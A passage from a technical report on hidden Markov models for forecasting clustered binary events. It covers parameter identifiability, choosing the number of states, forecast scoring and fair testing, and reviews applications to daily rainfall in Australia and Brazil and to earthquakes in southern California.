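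δ<sub>1</sub> δ<sub>2</sub> (π<sub>2</sub> − π<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> × *w*<sup>*h*</sup>

where *w* is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. The autocovariances at every lag, however many the analyst computes, therefore depend on just two numbers, the constant in front and *w*. Together with the mean, that makes three.

Quite different models can agree on all three. The table compares the example with an alternative in which the active state is rarer and more intense:

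| | Example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Event probability, quiet | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Event probability, active | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Quiet to active | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Active to quiet | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Share of steps active | 20% | 10% |
| Base rate | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Correlation between neighbours | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Forecast after one event | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Forecast after two events | 0.388 | 0.475 |
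| Chance of three events in a row | 0.0170 | 0.0208 |

These two models and a family of others have the same correlation at every lag. Across the family, the active state covers about 4% to 38% of steps, and its event probability ranges from 1 down to 0.37.

Patterns of three observations settle the matter. Critch (2012), in *Binary Hidden Markov Models and Varieties*, derives formulas that recover the parameters from four frequencies. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the share of steps with an event, *m*<sub>12</sub> the share of neighbouring pairs in which both steps have one, *m*<sub>13</sub> the same for pairs two steps apart, and *m*<sub>123</sub> the share of triples with three events. Then

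*w* = (*m*<sub>13</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (*m*<sub>12</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>)

(π<sub>1</sub> + π<sub>2</sub>)/2 = (*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>13</sub> + *m*<sub>123</sub> − 2*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>12</sub>) / (2(*m*<sub>13</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>))

and the remaining parameters follow, apart from the labels. Both denominators are autocovariances. When events cluster only weakly, the formulas divide by something close to zero, and small errors in the frequencies become large errors in the parameters.

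Triples carry little information in a record of ordinary length. In 1,000 steps, the example produces an average of 17 triples of events and the alternative 21, counting overlaps. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of at least 4. In twenty years of monthly data, the averages are about 4 and 5, so an analyst can't reliably tell whether the active state is common and mild or rare and intense. This is even harder for rarer events, since the record may contain no triples at all.

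Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, worked out how much data any method needs. Two-state models become impossible to learn as they approach a series of independent observations, and they can do so in three ways: the process almost never enters (or almost never leaves) one state, the states hardly persist, or the states have nearly the same event probabilities. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to estimate the event probabilities to a given accuracy grows in proportion to

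1 / (*s*<sup>2</sup> *w*<sup>4</sup> *d*<sup>4</sup>)

where *s* is the smaller of the two switching probabilities and *d* is the distance between the states' event distributions. Halving *s* calls for four times as much data, and halving *w* or *d* for sixteen times as much. The result gives rates of growth and no actual number of steps. It does show that a better algorithm can't remove the problem, and Abraham and colleagues argue that the poor behaviour of EM in this region, which earlier researchers had noticed, comes mainly from the problem itself.

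A third state makes the model harder to identify. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that three consecutive observations are enough to identify a model with any number of states, but only if no state's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With zeros and ones, three states always break this condition. Triples from a stationary binary series provide only four independent frequencies, too few to determine a three-state model's nine parameters. The analyst has to rely on longer patterns, which are rarer.

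Models with different parameters can give similar forecasts. The example and the alternative give identical forecasts after a single observation and differ noticeably only after a run of events. Uncertainty about the parameters therefore weakens claims about what the states mean more than it weakens forecasts of the next event. Pooling several series provides more runs, which helps in estimating the parameters if the series share them.

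### How many states

*Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) proves, under stated assumptions, that the number of states would also be identifiable with unlimited data from a true HMM. With a finite record, the analyst has to weigh fit against complexity. A model with more states always fits at least as well, because the extra states can go unused. The likelihood ratio test, the standard test for comparing nested models, also fails here because its statistic is unbounded for models with too many states, as Gassiat and Rousseau note in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (2012).

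Most analysts use one of two scores, where *p* is the number of parameters and lower is better:

AIC = −2 log *L* + 2*p*

BIC = −2 log *L* + *p* log *T*

AIC estimates how well the model would predict new data, while BIC is designed to identify the model most likely to be true. A binary HMM with *m* states has *m*<sup>2</sup> parameters if the starting probabilities equal the long-run shares of time in each state, so a third state adds five. With 240 observations, the third state improves AIC only if log *L* rises by more than 5, and BIC only if it rises by more than 13.7.

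Pohle and colleagues tested these scores on simulated animal movements. The true process always had two states, but in seven of eight scenarios it also had some feature that the fitted models left out. Each scenario had 100 data sets of 5,000 observations, and the fitted models had two to five states. They also tested a third score, ICL, which resembles BIC but favours models whose states are clearly distinct. The table gives, for each score, the percentage of data sets in which the best-scoring model had two states.

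| Feature missing from the fitted models | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Outliers | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| Unusual distribution within a state | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Switching depends on time of day | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Individuals differ | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| Spell lengths not geometric | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Switching depends on the last two states | 0 | 2 | 92 |
| Observations dependent within a state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

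The extra states compensate for whatever the model leaves out. If real spells have a typical length, for example, a third state lets the model reproduce it, as the substate method in the previous section does deliberately. The first two kinds of misfit can't arise with binary data, because a single event probability fully describes a yes-or-no observation, but the others can. ICL's good results may not carry over to events. It tends to choose too few states when their distributions overlap, and those of binary states nearly always do, since both states can produce either observation.

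More data doesn't solve the problem. The gain in log-likelihood from using extra states to compensate for a misfit grows in proportion to the length of the record, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length. In two of the scenarios that Dupont and colleagues simulated, BIC's success rate with a time-of-day covariate halved when the series grew from 5,000 to 12,000 observations. Khalil and Leung fitted models with up to 30 states to 825,336 changes in the order book for Microsoft shares on a single trading day, and the 30-state model had the best BIC.

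BIC can also choose too few states. In Khalil and Leung's simulations, where the fitted family was correct, BIC chose the right number in 48.5% of data sets when there were eight states, and on average chose 1.7 too few. With three states and the most noise, it was right in all 100 data sets when states persisted with probability 0.95, but in only 16 when they persisted with probability 0.8. A short event series is more like this last case than like a day of share trading, so a BIC choice of two states is weak evidence that there are only two.

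Several researchers have proposed stricter methods. Dupont and colleagues penalize states that the process rarely visits and neighbouring states with similar means, so that unnecessary states merge. On hourly positions of eight narwhals, AIC selected eight states, BIC five and their method two. They prefer two states because that matches what biologists know of narwhal behaviour. This is a reasonable criterion for describing animals, but it is weak evidence of how well a model predicts. Khalil and Leung's own method, which looks for the point where extra states stop adding distinct behaviour, selected 15 states for the order book. When there were three true states, it found the exact number more often than BIC (79% against 67%), but it did much worse when there were eight (17%).

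The true number of states matters less for forecasting. Pohle and colleagues say that a model with the wrong number of states may forecast better if it fits more closely. It is therefore natural to compare the forecasts directly, as cross-validation does by fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. In earlier simulations by Celeux and Durand, which Pohle and colleagues cite, cross-validation was no better than BIC at finding the right number of states, but that is a different aim from forecasting well. *Sequential Bayesian Learning for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) compares models by adding up the logarithm of the probability that each one gave to every new observation just before it arrived. The five-state model hardly ever visited two of its states, and its running total was indistinguishable from that of the three-state model, so a forecaster would lose nothing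 by keeping three.

### Scoring a forecast

The share of correct yes-or-no predictions is a poor score for uncommon events. In the quiet/active example, saying "no" at every step is right 86% of the time. Forecasters score the probabilities themselves, usually with one of two formulas. For forecasts *f<sub>t</sub>* and outcomes *x<sub>t</sub>* over *n* steps,

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*f<sub>t</sub>* − *x<sub>t</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

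log score = −(1/*n*) Σ [ *x<sub>t</sub>* log *f<sub>t</sub>* + (1 − *x<sub>t</sub>*) log(1 − *f<sub>t</sub>*) ]

Lower is better for both scores, and both are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>, which is lowest when *f* = *q*.

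The log score penalizes underestimating the chance of a rare event much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than for the correct forecast, while the expected log score is 25% worse. A forecast of zero gets an infinite log score if the event happens. The log score is therefore more informative about rare disasters, but a few unexpected events can dominate it.

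Neither number means much without a reference forecast. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the reference's score, so it is 0 for a model that only matches the reference and 1 for a perfect one. The choice of reference can change the skill score greatly. In the example, always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120, while predicting with certainty that the last observation will repeat gives a worse score of 0.192. A model with a Brier score of 0.113 improves on the base rate by 6% and on repeating the last observation by 41%. For clustered events, the observed Markov model is a more useful reference and is harder to beat.

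### Running a fair test

A fair test reproduces what a forecaster could have done at the time:

1. Fit the model to the record up to some date, and choose the number of states with the same data.
2. Run the filter to that date and forecast the next step.
3. When the outcome is known, score the forecast, extend the record by one step and update the filter.
4. Refit the model at regular intervals, using either everything so far or a moving window of recent data.
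5. Treat the reference forecast in the same way, with a base rate computed only from the past.

A moving window suits a process whose parameters drift, but it discards data that may be needed to estimate them well. Some researchers, such as Chambers and colleagues, instead estimate the parameters once and use separate periods for fitting and forecasting. This is still an out-of-sample test, and a stricter one if conditions change. Even a careful rolling test on old data is weaker evidence than a prospective forecast, because the researcher usually knows the history when choosing the variables and the design.

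The easiest mistake with an HMM is to use smoothed states in step 2. Most software returns them by default, and they contain information from after the forecast date. In the earlier example of an event followed by a blank, the correct forecast for step three is 0.216. An analyst who first smooths over all three steps will instead get 0.345 if step three has an event and 0.181 if it doesn't, each shifted towards the outcome it is supposed to predict.

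This leak lowers the expected Brier score for step three from 0.170 to 0.118. A forecaster who knew the state at step two for certain, but nothing about step three, would average 0.142, so the leak makes the forecast look better than any forecast made without information from step three could be. Viterbi labels decoded from the whole record leak in the same way, as do parameters estimated from it. An analyst who trains another method on such labels, or who chooses the number of states by looking at test results, has the same problem, but it is harder to see.

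The test should also compare forecasts with real events. Comparing predicted states with states decoded by the same model, as Shearer does in a study of Middle East conflicts covered later, measures whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score combines two qualities, which are easier to understand separately. Calibration means that events follow 30% of the forecasts of 30%. Discrimination means that the forecasts are higher before events than before non-events. If the analyst sorts the forecasts into groups, with a share *g<sub>k</sub>* of all forecasts in group *k*, the score splits into three parts:

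Brier score = Σ *g<sub>k</sub>*(*f<sub>k</sub>* − *o<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ *g<sub>k</sub>*(*o<sub>k</sub>* − *o*)<sup>2</sup> + *o*(1 − *o*)

Here *f<sub>k</sub>* is the forecast in group *k*, *o<sub>k</sub>* is the share of its steps that had an event, and *o* is the share across all steps. The split is exact when all forecasts in a group are equal. The first part is the calibration error, the second improves the score as discrimination increases, and the third depends only on the events.

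A constant forecast equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so good calibration alone is not evidence of skill. Forecasts also look well calibrated more easily when they are checked in only a few groups. Chambers and colleagues, for example, divided almost 10,000 daily earthquake forecasts into two groups, the lowest 9,000 and the rest.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen step with an event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen step without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. Halving every forecast would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, so the AUC alone can't show that the probabilities are usable.

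### Why a correct model can have little skill

In the quiet/active example, the data come from the model and its parameters are exact. If the forecaster also knows the present state, the forecast for the next step is 0.41 when the process is active, which is 20% of the time, and 0.0725 otherwise. The variance of these forecasts is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.41 − 0.0725)<sup>2</sup> = 0.0182. They reduce the expected Brier score by this amount, which is only 15% of the base-rate forecast's score of 0.120.

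The remaining 85% is chance that no knowledge of the present or past can remove. Even in the active state, an event is a coin toss, and the state may change before the next step. A real forecaster, who has to infer the state from the record, does worse:

| Information used | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Last observation only | 4% |
| Whole record, filtered | 6–7% |
| True present state | 15% |

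The HMM's advantage over the observed Markov model is therefore only two or three percentage points, and estimation errors would reduce it. A gain this small is also hard to detect. The test would need several hundred steps, or decades of monthly data, before the filter's average improvement on the base rate exceeded twice its standard error.

For any two-state binary model, the maximum forecast skill *h* steps ahead is *A* × *w*<sup>2*h*</sup>, where *A* is the share of the series' variance that comes from differences between the states. In the example, *A* is 0.27 and *w* is 0.75, so the maximum falls to 8.5% two steps ahead and 1.5% five steps ahead. It can exceed 50% one step ahead only if *A* is above 0.5 and *w* is above 0.71, so the states must differ sharply in how often events occur and must also last.

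Other measures can make the same forecasts look better. With the true state known, the AUC in the example is 0.72, which many readers would consider respectable. The forecasts are also useful to anyone who can act on the difference between a 7% and a 41% chance of an attack.

An analyst can calculate this ceiling from the fitted parameters before testing the model. If the ceiling is 15% and the model achieves 5% on new data, that score is about what a correct model would produce. A skill of zero or less over a long test suggests that the estimates are poor or that the process has changed. A skill well above the ceiling suggests a data leak or structure in the events that the model has missed.

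## Daily rainfall

Rain gauges provide the kind of data an HMM needs, recording whether each day was wet or dry, often over decades and at many places at once. Modelling many places together is difficult because the number of possible patterns grows so quickly. Ten stations can be wet or dry in 1,024 patterns, so an observed Markov model linking today's pattern to yesterday's would have over a million transition probabilities. An HMM with four states has only 12, plus 40 probabilities of rain, one for each station in each state.

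*A Hidden Markov Model for Space‐Time Precipitation* (Zucchini and Guttorp, 1991) introduced the shared weather state described earlier, using data from one site in Washington and a network in the Great Plains.

### How one state links many stations

In this made-up example, every station has the same chances of rain:

| Weather state today | Chance of rain at each station | Wet state tomorrow | Dry state tomorrow |
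|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The region is in the wet state on 40% of days, and each station has rain on 38%. If two stations were independent, both would have rain on 14% of days. In the model, both have rain on 26% of days, because 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.262. The correlation between the stations is 0.50, although they are independent once the state is known. The hidden state also produces wet spells. Because the wet state tends to last, the chance of rain at a station is 53% after a rainy day, compared with 38% overall.

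A network also makes the state much easier to infer. If five of ten stations report rain, the probability of the wet state is 92%, and if four do, it is 25%. But even a forecaster who knows today's state for certain can only put the chance of rain tomorrow at 59% or 24%, depending on the state. By the formula in the previous section, knowing the state improves the Brier score over the base rate by at most 12% for tomorrow's forecast and by less than 1% three days ahead.

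### Letting the atmosphere change the transitions

After a few days, then, the basic model's forecast is the base rate, and it is the same in a drought year as in a flood year. Hughes and Guttorp (1994), in *A class of stochastic models for relating synoptic atmospheric patterns*, proposed a non-homogeneous HMM, in which atmospheric measurements alter the transition matrix. Hughes, Guttorp and Charles (1999), in *A non‐homogeneous hidden Markov model for precipitation occurrence*, applied it to 30 stations in south-western Australia. An earlier version, *A Nonhomogeneous Hidden Markov Model for Precipitation* (1997), gives the transition formula, which in this report's notation is

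Pr(*C<sub>t</sub>* = *j*, given *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> = *i* and *y<sub>t</sub>*) ∝ γ<sub>*ij*</sub> exp[ −½ (*y<sub>t</sub>* − μ<sub>*ij*</sub>) *V*<sup>−1</sup> (*y<sub>t</sub>* − μ<sub>*ij*</sub>)′ ]

The vector *y<sub>t</sub>* holds the day's atmospheric measurements, and γ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the baseline transition probability. The vector μ<sub>*ij*</sub> represents the conditions that favour a move from state *i* to state *j*, so the move becomes more likely as *y<sub>t</sub>* gets closer to μ<sub>*ij*</sub>. The covariance matrix of the measurements, *V*, puts them on a common scale. The sign ∝ means that the forecaster divides the results by their total over all *j* to make them add up to 1. In the model, the atmosphere affects rainfall only through the state.

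With two states and one measurement, the squared terms cancel and the formula becomes the log-odds formula given earlier for covariates, with slope (μ<sub>12</sub> − μ<sub>11</sub>)/*V*. Suppose the measurement is air pressure, in standard deviations from its average, so that *V* = 1. Let μ be −0.5 for a move from dry to wet and +0.5 for staying dry. If the baseline chance of moving from dry to wet is 0.2, it rises to 0.40 when pressure is one standard deviation below average and falls to 0.08 when pressure is one above.

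Hughes and colleagues had 15 winters of data, from 1978 to 1992, and counted a day as wet if more than 0.3 mm fell. They fitted the model to the first ten winters and kept the last five for testing. They chose three of 24 candidate measurements: average sea-level pressure, its north–south gradient, and an east–west gradient in the height of a pressure surface about 1.5 km up. Seven states had a better BIC score than six, but two of the seven had almost indistinguishable weather maps, so the researchers used six.

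The states resemble real weather patterns. One state, which covers 20% of days, has a strong cold front and a high chance of rain everywhere. The most common state, which covers 29% of days, has a large high-pressure system to the south-east and little rain anywhere. It is also the most persistent, but lasts only 2.7 days on average.

The model reproduced the observed rainfall statistics for the five reserved winters without systematic error. Average pressure had shifted slightly between the winters used to fit the model and the reserved ones. When Hughes and colleagues removed this shift from the inputs, the predicted chances of rain were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, so the atmospheric data did improve the predictions.

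This out-of-sample test measures how well the model estimates rainfall from observed atmospheric conditions. Each rainfall total covers the 24 hours to 9 a.m., and the atmospheric measurements are from 7 p.m. the evening before, ten hours into that period. To forecast rainfall with the model, a forecaster would first have to predict the pressure fields.

### Northeast Brazil

Ceará, a state in Brazil's semi-arid northeast, is a good place to try forecasting a whole season. Its rainy season depends heavily on the position of the Intertropical Convergence Zone, a belt of tropical rain clouds that shifts with sea temperatures. Farmers and reservoir managers there already use official seasonal forecasts.

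*Downscaling of Daily Rainfall Occurrence over Northeast Brazil* (Robertson, Kirshner and Smyth, 2004) models rainfall at 10 stations during the February–April wet seasons of 1975 to 2002. "Downscaling" means deriving local weather from a coarse, large-scale forecast or simulation. Four seasons had too many missing readings, which left 24 seasons of 90 days each. The researchers chose a model with four hidden states. One is wet at all the stations and another is dry at all of them. In the other two, rain is more likely in either the north or the south.

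The non-homogeneous version took its input from a general circulation model, a physical simulation of the global atmosphere. Such models use a grid of roughly 250 km, which is too coarse to predict rain at a single gauge, but they can indicate whether a region will have a wet season. Robertson and colleagues used one number per season, the simulated average rainfall over the region. All 90 days of a season therefore share a transition matrix, and the input can't help distinguish one day from another.

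The simulated rainfall followed the year-to-year changes in the average number of wet days well. Robertson and colleagues report that the HMM captured changes in the frequency of rain and of 10-day dry spells at only some individual stations. They ran the climate model with observed sea temperatures, which a real forecast would have to predict, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to the skill a forecaster would have had in January.

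Kirshner's 2005 thesis, *Modeling of Multivariate Time Series Using Hidden Markov Models*, used cross-validation to compare HMMs on the same data. In one version, Kirshner left out six consecutive seasons at a time, fitted each model to the other 18 and scored it on the missing six. The scores covered the log-likelihood of the missing seasons and how closely simulated rainfall matched them in correlation between stations and in persistence, the chance that a rainy day follows another. These tests suit a rainfall simulator, but they do not measure whether the model can predict which of the six seasons will be wet, and a homogeneous HMM has no information with which to do so.

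### Wet seasons and wet days

Kirshner says plainly that past rainfall alone doesn't allow accurate predictions for a specific day and place, but that a model with atmospheric information can give a reasonable idea of how wet a season will be. The made-up example makes it clear why both can be true. Suppose that the chance of moving from the dry state to the wet one depends on the year:

| | Dry year | Average year | Wet year |
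|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving from dry to wet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Share of days in the wet state | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of rain on any one day | 27.5% | 38% | 45% |
| Average wet days in a 90-day season | 24.8 | 34.2 | 40.5 |

If the three kinds of year are equally common, knowing which kind is coming explains about 51% of the variance in the number of wet days at a station. The same knowledge improves the Brier score for individual days by only about 2%. Whether a given day is wet is still mostly chance, but over 90 days much of that chance averages out, while the effect of the year adds up.

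Tebaldi, then a visiting scientist at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, found that monthly climate indices explained little of daily rainfall, because day-to-day variation obscured the slower signals. A model of daily rain needs daily pressure fields, which nobody can forecast accurately months ahead.

The quality of the climate input also limits the skill of seasonal forecasts. *Subseasonal-to-Interdecadal Variability of the Australian Monsoon Over North Queensland* (Robertson, Kirshner and colleagues, 2005) studied rainfall at 11 stations over the summers of 1958 to 1998. The hidden Markov model followed year-to-year changes markedly less well with inputs from a climate model than with those from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations.

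The fairest reference forecast comes from a simpler statistical method that uses the same climate model, such as canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear combinations of the climate-model output and the station data that vary together. When researchers gave both methods retrospective seasonal forecasts, their cross-validated skill was similar, so there is little reason to prefer the HMM for forecasting the number of wet days. However, the HMM also generates plausible daily sequences for each station, which the linear method can't produce by itself. Crop simulations need these sequences because 30 wet days spread evenly over a season and 30 in a row have very different effects on maize.

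### Known faults and their remedies

The basic HMM, with one fixed transition matrix, leaves out differences between years and so produces too few very dry and very wet seasons. In the example, the number of wet days in a season has a standard deviation of 6.5 if every year is average, but 9.1 if the three kinds of year alternate at random. The usual remedy is to make the transition probabilities depend on a seasonal input. *Products of Hidden Markov Models* (2012), which also uses the Ceará data, discusses that option and tries another, multiplying the probabilities from several HMMs, each with its own hidden chain.

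Nearby stations are another weak point. In the example, the correlation is 0.50 for any two stations, whether they are one kilometre apart or three hundred. Real neighbours agree more often than that, because they share hills and individual showers as well as the regional weather. In Australia, Hughes and colleagues found that the model with independent stations did well on the chance of rain and the length of wet spells but underestimated the strongest correlations. They replaced it with an autologistic model, which gives each pair of stations an extra term that depends on the distance and direction between them:

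Pr(*r*, given state *s*) ∝ exp( Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>si</sub> r<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*<*i*</sub> *b<sub>sij</sub> r<sub>i</sub> r<sub>j</sub>* )

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if station *i* is wet and 0 if it is dry. A positive *b<sub>sij</sub>* makes stations *i* and *j* more likely to agree, even within a state. The change added 24 parameters and raised the log-likelihood by 1,422, far more than the AIC or BIC penalty for those parameters. Making the probabilities add up to 1 requires a sum over all 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) patterns of wet and dry stations, so Hughes and colleagues had to approximate it by random sampling.

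In *Conditional Chow-Liu Tree Structures for Modeling Discrete-Valued Vector Time Series*, Kirshner, Smyth and Robertson (2012) join the stations within each state into a tree, a network with no loops, by linking the stations that carry the most information about each other. Ten stations need nine links, so each state has 19 parameters, compared with 1,023 for a full table of patterns. On the Ceará data, Kirshner compared the correlations between stations in simulated and real rainfall. The average error was 0.020 for a four-state model with independent stations and 0.010 for a three-state model with trees. Both errors are small, so the independence assumption did little harm on this widely spaced network. In Kirshner's simulations, richer models tended to overfit when the data came from the simple model.

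*Space–time modelling of precipitation by using a hidden Markov model* (Ailliot, Thompson and Thomson, 2009) models both the occurrence and the amount of rainfall. It uses a correlated normal distribution for each weather state. Values below a threshold count as dry, and a power transformation converts the rest into rainfall amounts.

Because each day's rain depends only on that day's hidden state, the model can put isolated wet days into what should be an unbroken dry spell. Kirshner and colleagues address this by also letting today's rain at the stations depend on yesterday's. *A nonparametric nonhomogeneous hidden Markov model for downscaling of multisite daily rainfall* (Mehrotra and Sharma, 2005) adds the previous day's average rainfall across 30 gauges near Sydney to the model and replaces the few discrete states with a continuous one.

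A state may also last longer than a geometric distribution predicts. In south-western Australia, high-pressure systems usually pass every five to seven days, but some stall and bring prolonged dry weather. Substates can represent a state's typical duration, and daily pressure data can help identify a stalled system. At individual stations in Ceará, however, Kirshner found that the lengths of wet and dry spells were often close to geometric. A two-state Markov chain on the rain itself can reproduce such spells.

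Hughes and colleagues expect these methods to fail where thunderstorms bring most of the rain, because storms develop on a scale too small to predict from regional pressure maps. They also warn about using the model for a changed climate, because the previous day's state can stand in for an omitted atmospheric variable but won't respond if that variable changes. They therefore prefer models with fewer states and more atmospheric variables.

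### Recent work and learned weather models

Grammenos (2025) used the Ceará data again in a master's thesis, *Hidden Markov Models and their application in modeling rainfall occurrence*. Grammenos also arrived at four states and found that the climate model's seasonal rainfall significantly affected the transitions between them. Other versions let this input change the chance of rain within each state. The best of these gave every station its own baseline but assumed that the climate affects all stations equally. Treating the years as separate sequences fitted slightly better than joining them into one series of 2,160 days, in which 1 February would follow the end of the previous year's season. Grammenos compared the versions by AIC and BIC, so the results are about fit and add little evidence on forecasting.

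Learned weather models are now the more serious competitors to HMMs for forecasting rain over the next week or two. These neural networks are trained on decades of reconstructed weather and start from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, moves forward 12 hours at a time and generates many possible versions of the next 15 days. The share of versions with rain at a given place estimates the chance of rain there. An HMM fitted only to past rainfall has no information about a front still over the ocean, so it is a poor tool for deciding which day to harvest.

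Neural networks can forecast whole seasons too. In *Short‑lead seasonal precipitation forecast in northeastern Brazil*, Pinheiro and Ouarda combined several networks to predict Ceará's February–April rainfall a month ahead from indices of slow climate oscillations. They tested the forecasts on 40 years of data, leaving out one year at a time. Their method is an alternative to the climate model that supplied the HMM's input, but an HMM could still turn the seasonal forecast into daily sequences.

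Simulation is also useful without any forecast. Touron (2017), in *Modeling rainfalls using a seasonal hidden Markov model*, built a rainfall generator for the French electricity company EDF, which has to plan for weather that affects both supply and demand. For this planning, the simulated rain has to be realistic but doesn't have to fall on the right days. In tests on stations across Germany, the generator closely reproduced the seasons, the daily amounts and the lengths of wet and dry spells.

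## Earthquakes in southern California and western Nevada

An earthquake catalogue lists only the events, unlike a rain gauge record, which has a reading for every day. Chambers and colleagues therefore used the waiting time between successive earthquakes as the observation in their HMM. They used the model to forecast the chance of an earthquake within one, five or ten days anywhere in southern California and western Nevada.

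Their catalogue contains 1,300 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more, from February 1932 to December 2008. A mainshock is the largest earthquake in a sequence, and the researchers had removed its foreshocks and aftershocks. The same team had already found that mainshocks still cluster slightly, in *Non-poissonian earthquake clustering and the hidden Markov model* (Ebel, Chambers and colleagues, 2007). In a California catalogue for 1932–2004, 296 mainshocks, about a quarter of the total, came within five days of the previous one. If mainshocks were independent and occurred at the same average rate, about a fifth would come that soon.

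### Short waits and long waits

Each step of the model is one earthquake. The hidden state sets the average length of the wait before it, and within a state the waits follow an exponential distribution. Chambers and colleagues fitted two states to the 601 earthquakes from February 1932 to July 1964:

| State | Average wait | Next wait is short | Next wait is long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.4 days | 0.446 | 0.554 |
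| Long | 21.1 days | 0.040 | 0.960 |

With these probabilities, 6.7% of waits are in the short state in the long run, but they are so brief that they take up only about 0.5% of the time. The short state therefore represents an occasional flurry of two or three earthquakes. Chambers and colleagues call the states statistical constructs, though they hope the states reflect physical conditions in the region.

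### A forecast from the days elapsed

Just after an earthquake, the filter gives *c<sub>s</sub>*, the probability that the wait now beginning is in state *s*. A forecaster who issues a forecast every morning also knows that *y* days have passed without another earthquake. If τ<sub>*s*</sub> is the average wait in state *s*, a wait in that state lasts at least *y* days with probability exp(−*y*/τ<sub>*s*</sub>). Multiplying by this probability and rescaling gives the updated probability of each state:

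*d<sub>s</sub>*(*y*) = *c<sub>s</sub>* exp(−*y*/τ<sub>*s*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *c<sub>r</sub>* exp(−*y*/τ<sub>*r*</sub>)

An exponential wait has no memory. However long it has lasted, the chance that it ends within the next *N* days is 1 − exp(−*N*/τ<sub>*s*</sub>). The forecast averages this chance over the states:

Pr(earthquake within *N* days) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *d<sub>s</sub>*(*y*) [1 − exp(−*N*/τ<sub>*s*</sub>)]

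The chance of another earthquake within one day is 51% in the short state and 4.6% in the long state. The table uses the fitted values to compare two situations. In the first, the last earthquake came after a long wait. In the second, an earthquake came after a long wait and another followed half a day later, and the table counts days from the later one.

| Days since the last earthquake | Chance within a day, single | Expected further wait, single | Chance within a day, pair | Expected further wait, pair |
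|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 20.3 days | 12.3% | 17.8 days |
| 1 | 5.6% | 20.7 days | 8.9% | 19.3 days |
| 2 | 5.1% | 20.9 days | 6.9% | 20.1 days |
| 5 | 4.7% | 21.1 days | 5.0% | 21.0 days |

After a single earthquake, the forecast falls close to its minimum of 4.6% within two or three days. Even a forecaster who was certain that the last wait had been short could forecast only 25%, because a flurry is more likely than not to stop after any given earthquake. The model also can't raise its forecast before the first earthquake of a flurry. That would take another kind of evidence, such as the electrical ground signals in the next section.

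### Why the expected wait grows

The table shows that the expected further wait for an earthquake grows as quiet days pass. Seismologists call this the waiting-time paradox, and it runs against the idea that a quiet region becomes "overdue". Whether it holds depends on the distribution of the waits. If earthquakes came at nearly regular intervals, the expected further wait would shrink.

In the HMM it always grows, as Chambers and colleagues prove. Within a state the expected further wait never changes, so the only thing that quiet days alter is the probability of each state. Short waits seldom last a week, and every day without an earthquake therefore moves probability towards the long state. The proof comes down to the speed at which the expected wait changes, which simplifies to

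(Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *d<sub>s</sub>* τ<sub>*s*</sub>) × (Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *d<sub>s</sub>* / τ<sub>*s*</sub>) − 1

The average of a set of positive numbers times the average of their reciprocals is greater than 1, unless the numbers are all equal, in which case it is exactly 1. The expected wait therefore grows as long as both states remain possible. Just after a single earthquake, it grows by about half a day for each day that passes. This growth slows quickly because the expected wait can never exceed 21.1 days.

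### The daily forecasts

Chambers and colleagues made 9,693 daily forecasts for June 1982 to December 2008, keeping the parameters from 1932–1964. The forecasts are retrospective, but each one uses only the waits up to that day. They ranged from 4.6% to 20.7%. To check them, the researchers compared the lowest 9,000 with the highest 693:

| Forecast period | Group | Average forecast | Earthquake followed |
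|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Lowest 9,000 | 4.70% | 4.93% |
| One day | Highest 693 | 6.72% | 5.92% |
| Five days | Lowest 9,000 | 21.2% | 22.0% |
| Five days | Highest 693 | 24.5% | 26.3% |
| Ten days | Lowest 9,000 | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| Ten days | Highest 693 | 40.6% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the method appears to identify times when earthquakes are more likely. Its forecasts are well calibrated, but so is a much simpler forecast that uses the average rate for 1932–1964 to give every day the same chance, about 4.9%. Earthquakes followed 5.0% of the test days.

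The evidence that the forecasts separated higher-risk days from lower-risk ones is weak. Earthquakes followed 41 of the 693 high one-day forecasts and 444 of the 9,000 low ones, a gap of 0.98 percentage points. If days are independent, the standard error of that gap is 0.86 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the right direction about one time in eight. The 2.02-point gap that the model forecast is also compatible with the data, so 26 years of daily forecasts were too few to tell whether the hidden states helped.

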